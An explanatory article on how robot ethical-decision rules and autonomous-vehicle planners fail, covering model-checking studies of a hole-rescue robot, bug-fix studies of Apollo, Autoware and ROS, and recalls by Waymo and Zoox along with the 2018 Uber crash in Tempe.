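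The 14 failures therefore happened because the rule had no way to choose between equally endangered people and then stick to the choice. The researchers left this out on purpose, because they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma and thought that ethicists should decide whom to rescue. In a commercial robot, the same gap could easily be an oversight, and no test with only one human would have exposed it. A test oracle that judged each half-second decision separately might also have passed all of them, since moving towards a person in danger is reasonable each time.

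### The same idea on a grid

Thirty-three runs cover only a few of the ways two humans can approach a hole. To check all of them, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the system in a world small enough for a model checker to search completely (*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, 2015). The world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

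The new engine filtered the actions in order of priority. Let $S_{\text{human}}(a)$ be the total severity of the outcomes that action $a$ is predicted to have for humans, and $S_{\text{robot}}(a)$ the same for the robot. From the available actions $A$, the engine keeps

$$A_1 = \arg\min_{a \in A} S_{\text{human}}(a), \qquad A_2 = \arg\min_{a \in A_1} S_{\text{robot}}(a)$$

The robot first keeps the actions that are least bad for humans, then narrows those to the ones least bad for itself. It takes whichever remaining action brings it nearest to its goal.

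The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, but it could not prove that no human ever fell, because some did. In several situations the hole lay between the robot and a human in danger, so the robot could not reach the human in a straight line without falling in. The researchers then tried a narrower property, that a human never falls if the robot has a safe path to them while they are in danger. The checker proved this for both humans.

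A second tool, which calculates probabilities, gave a less reassuring picture. Human 1 never fell, but human 2 fell with probability 0.71875. (This is exactly 23/32, a plausible result in a world where the only chance events are coin flips.)

The proof and the probability are compatible because the proved property applies only when the robot has a safe path to the human in danger, and whenever human 2 fell, the robot had never had such a path. Someone who read only the proof might think human 2 was well protected.

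### From 0.71875 back to the far corner

At the start, neither human was close enough to the hole for the engine to predict a fall, so every safe move scored the same and the distance rule decided between them. The robot could not reach the goal in one move, so it went to the safely reachable point nearest the goal, which was a far corner. It chose the same corner every time, so when both humans then moved towards the hole together, the hole was always between the robot and human 2.

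With the columns and rows numbered from 0 to 4, the hole is at (2,2). If the robot starts at (0,2) and its goal is directly opposite at (4,2), a move to (3,2) goes through the hole, a move to (4,3) cuts into it, and a move to (3,3) touches its corner. The mirror-image moves to (4,1) and (3,1) also fail. The nearest safe squares to the goal are the corners (4,0) and (4,4), which are equally far from it. A program that always breaks this tie the same way will always leave the same human on the wrong side of the hole.

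Dennis and colleagues write that the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random from the equally good squares. In a symmetrical layout, though, a random choice would mostly share the risk between the two humans. The tie-break explains why human 2 fell rather than human 1, but the reason anyone fell has to do with the engine simulating only one action ahead. The researchers list this as a limitation, since the engine cannot detect when a harmless move now will leave only bad moves later.

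The 72% figure does not apply to the physical robot, which could not cross its arena in one step and faced humans who moved steadily towards the hole. Humans also fell for different reasons. On the grid, the robot had gone to the wrong corner, while in the arena it kept changing direction. An investigator who grouped the incidents only by outcome would have missed this difference, because both would have been recorded as "human fell into hole".

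### How a line-drawing bug would hide the hole

In all these failures, the robot's choice followed from its software's predictions. A defect in the prediction itself would be harder to spot. On the grid, the engine predicted whether the robot would fall by listing the squares a straight move would cross and checking whether the hole was among them.

Bresenham's algorithm, which programmers use to draw lines on screens, is a well-known way to list the squares along a line. Playtechs' *Raytracing on a grid* (2007), a programming tutorial, warns that the algorithm's usual form leaves out some squares the line crosses. Dennis and colleagues avoided this by using a "super-cover" version, which lists every square the line touches.

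Suppose, as a made-up example, that they had used the plain version and the robot considers a move from (0,0) to (3,2), a line that rises two rows over three columns. Plain Bresenham takes the line's height at the middle of each column and rounds it to the nearest row.

| Column | Height of the line | Plain Bresenham | Super-cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 1 | 0.67 | (1,1) | (1,0), (1,1) |
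| 2 | 1.33 | (2,1) | (2,1), **(2,2)** |
| 3 | 2 | (3,2) | (3,2) |

The line enters the hole's square a quarter of the way from the middle of column 2 to the middle of column 3, and crosses its corner for about 0.3 of a square's width. Plain Bresenham never lists that square, so the engine gives the move a robot score of 0 when it should be 10. If the humans are equally safe whatever the robot does, and (3,2) is the safe-looking square nearest the goal, the robot drives into the hole even though the selection rule has worked as intended.

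This is the same problem as the drone and the thin pole, but with one check per column instead of one every tenth of a second. Casual testing would also miss the bug. Of the six moves from (0,0) that touch the hole, plain Bresenham catches the two along the diagonal, which a tester would probably try first. It misses two others, and whether it catches the last two depends on how it rounds a half.

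Model checking the whole program might not reveal the bug. If the simulated world used the same routine to decide whether the robot had fallen into the hole, it would never record the fall, and the checker could "prove" that the robot always avoids the hole.

### Checking the choice without the world

Dennis and colleagues also tested the consequence engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, and robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 for all four actions, and the model checker went through every one.

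The check proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same. It selects an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every alternative would either do that too or harm a human.

Such a check can catch mistakes. If someone mistypes the score for a collision as 40 instead of 4, the engine will let a human fall into the hole to avoid a collision, and the checker will find a combination of outcomes that breaks the first property.

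The check cannot catch the Bresenham bug, because it never runs the line-drawing code. Instead, the checker generates every combination of predictions itself. These include "The robot will be safe", and the engine responds to that prediction correctly. The proof shows that if the predictions are true, the engine picks the action that its priorities rank as least harmful. Because the checker tries every combination, this result holds however the world behaves, but for the same reason it doesn't show which predictions are true.

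### A planner that adds its own candidates

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of a more developed design on two small humanoid NAO robots. One again played the human. The 3-by-2.5-metre arena contained a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B. The researchers used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a simple ethical code for the test. These laws rank protecting humans above obeying orders, and obeying orders above self-protection.

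The robot's ordinary controller generated only two destinations, A and B. If both left the human too close to danger, a planner module added three more on the human's predicted path: the earliest point where the robot could intercept the human and two points further along. An "ethical decision module" then compared all five, and a recorder logged the reasons for the choice.

The researchers describe five tests, each with one run that they consider representative of several.

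| Test | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Its own goal is A, and the human stands still | Went to B |
| 2. Obedience | The human orders it to A | Went to A |
| 3. Save human | The human walks towards A, and the robot's goal is B | Intercepted the human, then went to B |
| 4. Save human and obey | The human walks towards A and has ordered the robot there | Intercepted the human, then went to A |
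| 5. Save human, extra rules | As in test 3, with a preference for arriving early | Intercepted the human closer to A, then went to B |

The faults Bremner and colleagues describe are errors in the simulated walking times. They report no coding error in the planner module. In test 3, the timing errors made the robot reach the human from the side instead of waiting on the path ahead. The robot still succeeded because it replanned about once a second and walked twice as fast as the human. In test 5, the researchers added a rule for when the human is far from danger. It favours the point where the robot would wait longest before the human arrived. The extra waiting time made up for the timing errors, so the robot met the human on the path.

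As well as adding the new rule, the researchers reduced the configured danger distance from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. Without this the new rule would have had no effect, because the module moves on to the next rule only when both options are outside the danger distance and so count as equal. In test 3, the two best interception points were both within 1.5 metres of A, so the module applied the self-protection rule and chose the one further away. At 1 metre both counted as safe, and the module could use the waiting-time rule to choose between them.

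The researchers acknowledge that their method of generating interception points suits this one experiment and will not generalise well. The method also depends heavily on the software's prediction that the human is walking towards whichever object lies closest to their line of travel. If the software wrongly predicts that the human is heading for B, it detects no danger, and the planner module never adds the interception points. The decision module then ranks A and B correctly, but its list lacks the action that would have saved the human, just as the delivery robot's list of objects lacked the cyclist.

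### What the 2019 proof took for granted

For the proof, the checker again tried every possible input instead of using a model of the world. The inputs this time were comparisons between options, which Dennis and Fisher (2024) call annotations in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. For each pair of options and each law, the checker tried "the first is better", "the second is better" and "they are equal". With two options, it confirmed within a minute that the module's choices followed the order of the laws. With three, there were so many combinations that the researchers stopped the search after a week.

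The researchers also tested the property that the module always selects an option, and the checker quickly found a case in which it does not. If option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3, and option 3 beats option 1, no option is best and the module selects none. Real distances cannot form such a circle, so this was a false alarm. After the researchers limited the checker to consistent comparisons, it proved all the properties for three options, taking about three days for each property.

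They argue that three options are enough because the planner module adds three. In tests 3 to 5, however, the robot compared five options, those three plus A and B.

In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue informally that the robot's real comparisons are always consistent. They assume that no two options ever have exactly the same distance or time, and leave removing that assumption to future work. The assumption excludes a case where the robot might select nothing. Under the published rule, if two options were equally good on all three laws and had identical waiting times, the module would have no winner. Exact ties should be rare with measured distances.

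The proof also doesn't cover the code that turns distances into comparisons. If a programmer reversed an inequality sign there, the robot would choose the option that left the human nearer to danger. Every proof would still succeed, though physical tests could reveal the error. The paper's printed definition of "better" has its inequalities reversed in this way, but the robot behaved correctly in the physical tests, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

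A system can make correct comparisons and implement its rule correctly but still choose badly if the rule is wrong for the situation. Dennis and Fisher give an example from a simulated smart home they helped develop. If a fire broke out at night, the home was supposed to switch on the lights and evacuate people. Its ethical rule prohibited using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers had given people being safe a value of +10 and "lights on" a value of −1, because lights consume electricity. People needed the lights to find their way out, so the system classed the lighting as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation.

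Checking that the program follows its rule would not detect this. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also checking specific scenarios where people already know the right answer, such as "always evacuate if there is a fire". They add that the system's developers could not agree on how to fix the rule.

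## How common are planner defects in published robot software?

Roughly a quarter of the bugs researchers have counted in Apollo and Autoware, the two most-studied open-source driving systems, involve the planner. These counts cover only bugs that programmers noticed and fixed, so any conclusion about planners depends on how each research team chose its sample.

Most of the samples come from GitHub, the website where both projects publish their code. To change the code, a programmer submits a "pull request" containing the change and usually an explanation. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it into the code. A merged pull request that fixes a bug is good evidence that the bug existed.

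### The first large count

In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) searched merged pull requests up to mid-2019 for words such as "fix", "error" and "fault" in their tags and titles, and found 766. Two researchers read each one and recorded the bug's root cause, its symptom and the component it was in. The final set has 499 bugs, although 45 of the Autoware entries are duplicates.

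The two most common causes were wrongly implemented algorithms (139 bugs) and wrong configuration (136). More than half of the configuration bugs only prevented the software from compiling or installing.

The planner had 135 bugs, or 27% of the total, followed by perception with 83 and localisation with 57. Planner bugs also had different effects from the rest:

| Effect | Planner bugs (135) | All other bugs (364) |
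|---|---|---|
| Vehicle drove wrongly | 90 (67%) | 50 (14%) |
| Software crashed | 8 (6%) | 45 (12%) |
| Software would not build | 4 (3%) | 77 (21%) |

The most common driving errors in the planner were wrong speeds (29), wrong trajectories (21) and poor positioning in the lane (17). In most of these cases the program kept running, so a test that checked only for software crashes would have passed.

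Garcia and colleagues counted a bug as a safety or security problem only when its report clearly described one, and only five of the 499 bugs (1%) met that standard. They think many of the driving bugs were probably safety-critical too. The 1% figure therefore depends more on how programmers write bug reports than on how dangerous the bugs were.

### What 1,331 fixes changed

Two of the same researchers later worked on a larger study of the two projects, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025), which ran to November 2023. The team again searched merged pull requests for bug-related words, but kept only those that changed a single file, so that each would contain few bugs. After removing 62 that were duplicates or not real fixes, they had 338 from Apollo and 993 from Autoware. Two team members, who had contributed code to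 both projects, labelled each fix.

The labels describe the kind of repair the programmer made. The most common, with 22.9% of the labels, was "path planning optimisation", which covers corrections to path and speed planning, including lane changes and obstacle avoidance. Corrections to how data passes between parts of the program came next with 13.6%, followed by configuration changes with 7.3%.

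These are percentages of labels, not bugs, because one fix could have several labels. Chen and colleagues counted 548 instances of the path-planning label in the planner, which implies about 2,400 labels for the 1,331 fixes. If each instance came from a different fix, 41% of the fixes involved path planning. The share is lower if some fixes had the label more than once.

The two projects also changed places between the studies:

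| Measure | Apollo | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs located in the planner, to mid-2019 (Garcia and colleagues) | 38% | 16% |
| Share of fix labels for path planning, to late 2023 (Chen and colleagues) | 9% | 27% |

The two rows measure different things, but that probably isn't the only reason the order reversed. Chen and colleagues suggest that Autoware's figure is higher because its planner has more code and its maintainers accept more changes from outside contributors, while Apollo's maintainers tended to merge changes from Baidu's own employees. Autoware had also just been through a major redesign. A high share may therefore mean that many people were working on a planner, not that it was unusually bad. Autoware supplied three quarters of the fixes, so the combined figure of 22.9% mostly describes Autoware.

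The researchers also counted more specific repairs. These were the commonest in the planner:

| What the programmer changed | Times |
|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 98 |
| Stopping and parking | 88 |
| Speed | 76 |
| Rules for changing lanes | 60 |
| Turning | 23 |
| Planning the start of a trip | 22 |
| Planning the arrival at the goal | 22 |
| The area the vehicle may drive in | 20 |

Obstacle avoidance includes manoeuvres such as passing a parked van, for which Autoware alone has a long list of thresholds and exceptions. Across both systems, programmers added a missing condition 147 times and changed an existing one 123 times. Conditions in a planner are often decision rules, but the published totals do not separate them from conditions in other components.

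Chen and colleagues write that some kinds of bug are "recurrent and more challenging to exterminate". Their data show that bugs were recurrent only in the sense that programmers had to correct obstacle avoidance and stopping repeatedly. The researchers did not track whether a bug came back after a fix, or how long each fix took. The 98 repairs to obstacle avoidance could mean that the code was badly designed, that the problem is hard, or that people tested this part the most.

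### Two fixes in detail

One of the path-planning fixes corrected where the vehicle planned to stop. The planner called the function "overwriteStopPoint" with the wrong data. The programmer moved the call, changed where the function got the stop point from, and changed how the planner assembled the trajectory. Without the fix, the vehicle would have planned to stop at a point that did not properly match its route and the obstacles on it, so it could have stopped too early or too late.

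The second fix changed a single word. Autoware can learn the state of a traffic light from its own perception software or from an external source. If the perception software's last message is too old, the program is supposed to delete it. Instead, it deleted the external message and kept the old one:

| | What the program deleted |
|---|---|
| Before the fix | `latest_external_msg_.signals` |
| After the fix | `latest_perception_msg_.signals` |

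Suppose the cameras last saw a green light, then lost sight of it, and the external source now reports red. Without the fix, the program would discard the red signal and keep the green one, and the planner could send the vehicle through the junction. Chen and colleagues give this fix as an example of "environmental adaptability", not path planning. Their planner figures therefore leave out some bugs that would make a planner choose a dangerous action by giving it wrong information.

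### Robots other than cars

Many other robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs handle tasks such as sensing and planning and send each other messages. In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025), Zhixiang Chen and colleagues studied bugs in how these programs interact with each other, with hardware and with the robot's surroundings. They searched 1,402 closed bug reports and pull requests from ten projects, confirmed 364 interaction bugs, and picked 121 of them at random.

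The effect on the robot could be determined for 86 of the 121 bugs. The largest group, 27 bugs, crashed the software. Nine affected planning: four produced paths through obstacles, four produced paths that exceeded the robot's physical limits or left the map, and one led to a wrong decision about what to do next.

Four out of 86 is about 5%, but this is not the share of all ROS bugs that cause collisions, because the sample contains only interaction bugs. It would exclude an error inside the planner itself, such as a wrong weight in a cost function.

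The team's examples show how differently such bugs can behave:

- **MoveIt 2**, which plans movements for robot arms, left some collision shapes out of the scene it used for checking. The arm could therefore plan a movement into an obstacle and pass its own check, much as the delivery robot's planner could not detect a cyclist that a filter had deleted.
- **Navigation2**, which steers mobile robots, was supposed to compute a new path every second. A bug prevented this, so when something blocked the robot's way, the robot hesitated in front of it for a long time.
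- In another Navigation2 bug, a setting that the user had switched off still affected the calculation of the robot's minimum turning radius. The planner therefore assumed that the robot could turn more tightly than it really could.

An older collection, *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024), contains 221 bugs from seven ROS systems, which the researchers recreated to help others develop and test bug-finding tools. They chose varied systems that they knew well. Most of the bugs come from drivers, communication software and a geometry library. Care-O-bot, a service robot whose software includes a path planner, accounts for only 11. The researchers warn that their numbers do not represent ROS software as a whole. The numbers are even less useful for estimating how common planner bugs are.

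The collection shows how a mistake outside the planner can make it go wrong. In the software for Motoman industrial arms, the model of the arm had an incorrectly specified joint. The planner, display and simulator all used this model, so an engineer who checked a movement in the simulator could have missed the problem.

It also shows that only 15 of the 156 bugs that caused a failure when the software started or ran had a fix that included a test. Without a test, a later change could bring the bug back unnoticed. About 64% of all fixes changed only one file. If the proportion is similar in Apollo and Autoware, Chen and colleagues' single-file rule left out about a third of the fixes there, possibly the more complicated ones.

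### What the counts leave out

A bug count gives every bug the same weight. Repairing the delivery robot's filter would count as one fix, and so would correcting a code comment, which has no effect on the robot. Chen and colleagues recorded 109 changes of that kind in Apollo and Autoware. They suggest judging severity by symptoms, ranking crashes above display errors and bugs with no symptoms. This makes sense for many programs, but a planner bug can be dangerous long before anyone sees a symptom.

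The counts also leave out bugs that nobody has found or fixed. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) collected 33 defects in Navigation2 by inspecting its code as well as reading bug reports and past fixes. Fourteen of them, including three of the six in the planning code, had no public fix, so a study of merged pull requests would have missed them. Kim and colleagues likewise found dangerous behaviour in Apollo by generating driving situations instead of reading reports.

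Tuzikov looked specifically for errors in collision checks for robots with complicated outlines and found almost none to include in the collection. Such errors may be rare, but the collection accepted only defects that measurably changed the robot's behavior in repeated simulations, and a collision check that fails only at certain angles might not meet that standard.

Strict selection can also distort how common each kind of bug appears. *Robo-SWE* (Haratian, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) started with 61,655 merged pull requests from robotics projects and ended with 236 fixes that coding tools could attempt. Each fix had to come with a bug report and with tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. Of the 103 fixes from ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, 45 were for navigation and mobile robots and only one was for perception. Perception software surely has more bugs than that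 suggests. Its fixes may be less likely to come with a suitable report and tests, or the selected projects may contain little perception code.

None of these studies covers the private code of companies such as Waymo or Zoox. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that closed-source projects may have different bug patterns because their developers work differently. A company with a large fleet can find bugs that an open-source project never encounters, but it may also have more code in which to make mistakes, and outsiders cannot count the bugs it finds or the mistakes it makes.

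The studies also don't measure how often a bug affects a robot in use. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes 10,000 trips a day. One bug makes a robot stop unnecessarily on one trip in 100, and another makes it pull out in front of a cyclist on one trip in a million. The first happens 100 times a day, so someone will probably report it within hours. The second, more dangerous bug happens about once every 100 days, so a count made in the first month would probably miss it.

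## Which planner faults have reached public roads?

Investigators and companies have traced dangerous driving on public roads to rules about where pedestrians cross, when to brake, how to treat a stopped school bus and what to do at a line of traffic cones. Most public information about these faults comes from the companies' own short filings. The main exception is a fatal crash in 2018, for which an independent agency examined the car's data and published a detailed account.

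### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was roughly 110 metres away. Braking at 6 m/s², it could have stopped in about 33 metres. The NTSB identified three features of the software that kept the car from using that distance:

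- **Pedestrians.** The designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.
- **Path history.** The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road.
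- **Delayed braking.** When the software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact, which left 0.2 seconds.

The first two features affected prediction, and the third affected the planner's response. The delay was most obviously harmful in the last second, but the car would have had far more time to respond if the software had predicted the crossing when it first detected the pedestrian. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

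### A courtesy rule and a stopped school bus

The best-documented case of a misplaced priority is Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025. (A recall of this kind does not bring cars back to a garage. The company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and usually corrects it with a software update.)

When children get on or off an American school bus, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers must wait. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses, but some drove on before the lights went off or the arm folded back.

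Waymo attributes this to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus moved on if the software determined that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was in the way when the car should have kept waiting.

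| Software | Could it wrongly find that the waiting car is in the way? | Which rule wins if it does? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | Not in any known case | Get out of the way | The car waits |
| August release | Yes, sometimes | Get out of the way | The car drives past the bus |
| November repair | Possibly | Stay stopped for the bus | The car waits |

The priority was therefore a latent defect until a change elsewhere in the software activated it. The delivery robot's filter became dangerous in the same way, when a programmer let the robot leave its lane.

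Waymo changed the priority so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer outranks staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. This fix should work even when a prediction is wrong. Restoring the old prediction method would probably also have stopped the incidents, but it would have left the bad priority in place, where a later change could trigger it again. Waymo does not disclose whether it also corrected the predictions, and the same update included other improvements to driving around school buses, so a later fall in incidents would not show which change had worked.

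| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule |
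| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, since they all ran the affected software.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its investigation, gave Waymo's mileage as about two million miles a week. At that rate, there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a test driver could easily have covered thousands of miles without seeing the fault.

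NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October after a media report from Atlanta. A Waymo car had come out of a side street beside a stopped bus, halted, and then driven around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to children who were getting off. This happened on 22 September, the same date as Waymo's first known case, but the two may be different events. Waymo gives no location for its case and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA describes one that stopped.

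### The same outcome without the same cause

On the morning of 12 January 2026, almost two months after Waymo finished updating its cars, one of them passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, while children were boarding. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), draws on video of the incident.

The empty car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise its driverless cars. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting, but nobody crashed.

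The immediate cause of this event was a person's wrong answer, although the outcome was similar to those of the autumn incidents. The November repair probably could not have prevented it, because a rule about staying stopped for active signals does not help once the car is treating the signals as inactive.

The answer may not be the whole explanation, because the system's design let a single "No" release a car whose own software suspected an active school bus. The designers could instead have made the planner require a second opinion, or wait for as long as its cameras showed the stop arm. The previous month, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what criteria the car or the remote staff used to decide that the car could proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The NTSB is still investigating and has not named a probable cause.

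Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the recall repair was complete. In November 2026 the regulator opened a "recall query", a review of whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The later incidents show that the repair did not end the problem, but not that the repaired rule failed. Some could have come from wrong remote answers, others from failures to recognise a bus, and others from the old priority still applying in circumstances the update did not cover. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the query, reports Waymo's reply that it had improved its cars' behaviour considerably and had received no citations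 since March. The lack of citations is weak evidence that there were no violations, since a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it.

### Between the cones

Waymo's construction-zone recall of June 2026 covered 13 occasions on which its cars drove into closed parts of freeways. They fall into two clusters.

The first events were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo reports that the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of freeway closures.

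The second came on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

The "and/or" covers two different faults. Suppose a car approaches a slow lorry with a coned-off lane beside it. If the software recognises the closure but ranks avoiding the lorry above staying out of the closed lane, the planner has made a bad choice despite having the right information. If the software does not recognise the closure, it treats the empty lane as an ordinary way around the lorry, and even a planner with the right priorities could enter it. Waymo does not say how many of the seven cars had each fault, or whether some had both.

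The April measures may have done little to prevent the May events because they addressed a different situation. A list of planned closures can keep a car away from a ramp the road authority has announced it will shut, but it does not change how the car responds to cones at an unlisted closure.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. Waymo's first version of the filing, dated 17 June, promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The version of 2 July is more specific. According to Waymo, the June update:

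- improves recognition of construction zones;
- gives construction zones a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards;
- slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone; and
- improves its response to emergency vehicles in such a zone.

The third change is useful because it does not require a definite detection. A planner that responds only to a definite "construction zone" label can drive at full speed through a zone that its perception software rates as only possible. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began the update on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

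### Did the June repair fail?

Waymo filed two more recalls in November 2026, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and one concerning intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November. None of the events caused a collision or injury.

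Rivers also describes a car that tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, which it called an "imminent hazard". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide soon afterwards.

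The June repair therefore failed to prevent what it was meant to prevent, though it is less clear whether the corrected priority itself failed. Waymo described the new problem as "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The software might still fail to recognise some closures, still rank another hazard above them, or lack a good way to leave a closed lane.

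The June repair may also not have covered the roadblock. Waymo had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but police can slow traffic outside construction zones too.

The counts also don't show whether the repair reduced the rate of such events. Cars entered construction zones 13 times from 11 April to 18 May and closed lanes 11 times from 1 October to 9 November, but comparing the risk per mile would require the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

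Press reports disagree on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall and says the vehicles use Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents, mentions a report that gives 3,871. The June recall, which covered only fifth-generation vehicles, had the same number, so someone may have copied it from the older filing. Rivers's figure is more likely to be right, because it comes from the new documents and fits the wider range of vehicles. The wider range also means that some of the autumn events could have involved sixth-generation cars.

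Waymo had repaired the problem behind the other November recall by 6 November. A car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A designer has to decide how long an instruction to stop should last once the person who gave it is out of sight. Uber's software had discarded Herzberg's path history when her label changed, and Cruise's had mispredicted the movement of a bus whose front half was no longer in view. Waymo's published explanation does not establish whether its software lost track of the officer or kept the instruction but gave it too little weight.

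### Detecting the danger and driving on

In other cases the software had detected the danger. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed, and drove in. Waymo defines the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

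This looks more like a planner fault than the construction-zone cases do, because the car had the warning it needed. Slowing is a reasonable response to a puddle but not to water deep enough to make a driver lose control. The planner may have penalised flood water too lightly or lacked a rule to stop when the road might be impassable, and either fault would produce the same behaviour.

Waymo was more specific in its 2024 utility-pole recall. Its software had given some poles too low a "damage score", a value that an engineer could look for in a log.

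Vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, sometimes crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections, and a few stopped in front of oncoming traffic. The problem had no single cause. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 332 vehicles. After one made a wide right turn into the opposing lane on 26 August 2025, the company monitored its fleet until 5 December and found 62 such crossings.

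Zoox names several root causes:

- software that mislabelled double-parked vehicles;
- unexpected changes of route; and
- badly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic.

Even if an engineer corrected all the labels, cars could still cross the line for the other two reasons. Something similar happened at Zoox, where an update on 7 November dealt with only some of the events and another was needed on 19 December. No collisions had occurred.

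In both the third cause and Waymo's school-bus fault, a rule meant to keep the car out of other people's way could put it somewhere more dangerous. Such rules are useful because a driverless car that blocks a junction is a nuisance and sometimes a hazard. But a rule that moves the car needs a check that the new position is safer than the old one.

### The dispute over quick fixes

The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that these recalls reveal a fault in Waymo's process as well as in its software. Writing after the June recall, he counted three problems: school buses, floods and construction zones. In each case, Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and more incidents followed. He thinks a company that put safety first would have investigated and restricted driving after the first construction-zone event, on 11 April, instead of waiting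 for five more. He allows that Waymo may have begun such a process without saying so.

He objects more broadly to using operating restrictions instead of repairing the fault. A restriction works only if the company can predict where and when the dangerous situation will arise. After the flood, Waymo imposed such restrictions, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding while it worked on a final remedy. Until that remedy arrived, a car that met unexpected water could still respond as the first one had. NHTSA told Waymo to amend the filing because it did not describe the remedy.

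| Problem | First response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Software update in November 2025 | Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after it |
| Floods | Operating restrictions | A car drove into flood water on 20 April 2026, and Waymo added more restrictions |
| Planned freeway closures | Freeway restrictions, then better awareness of closures | Seven cars drove between cones on 18 May |
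| Freeway construction zones | Restrictions, then a software update in June 2026 | Eleven entries into closed lanes from October to November |

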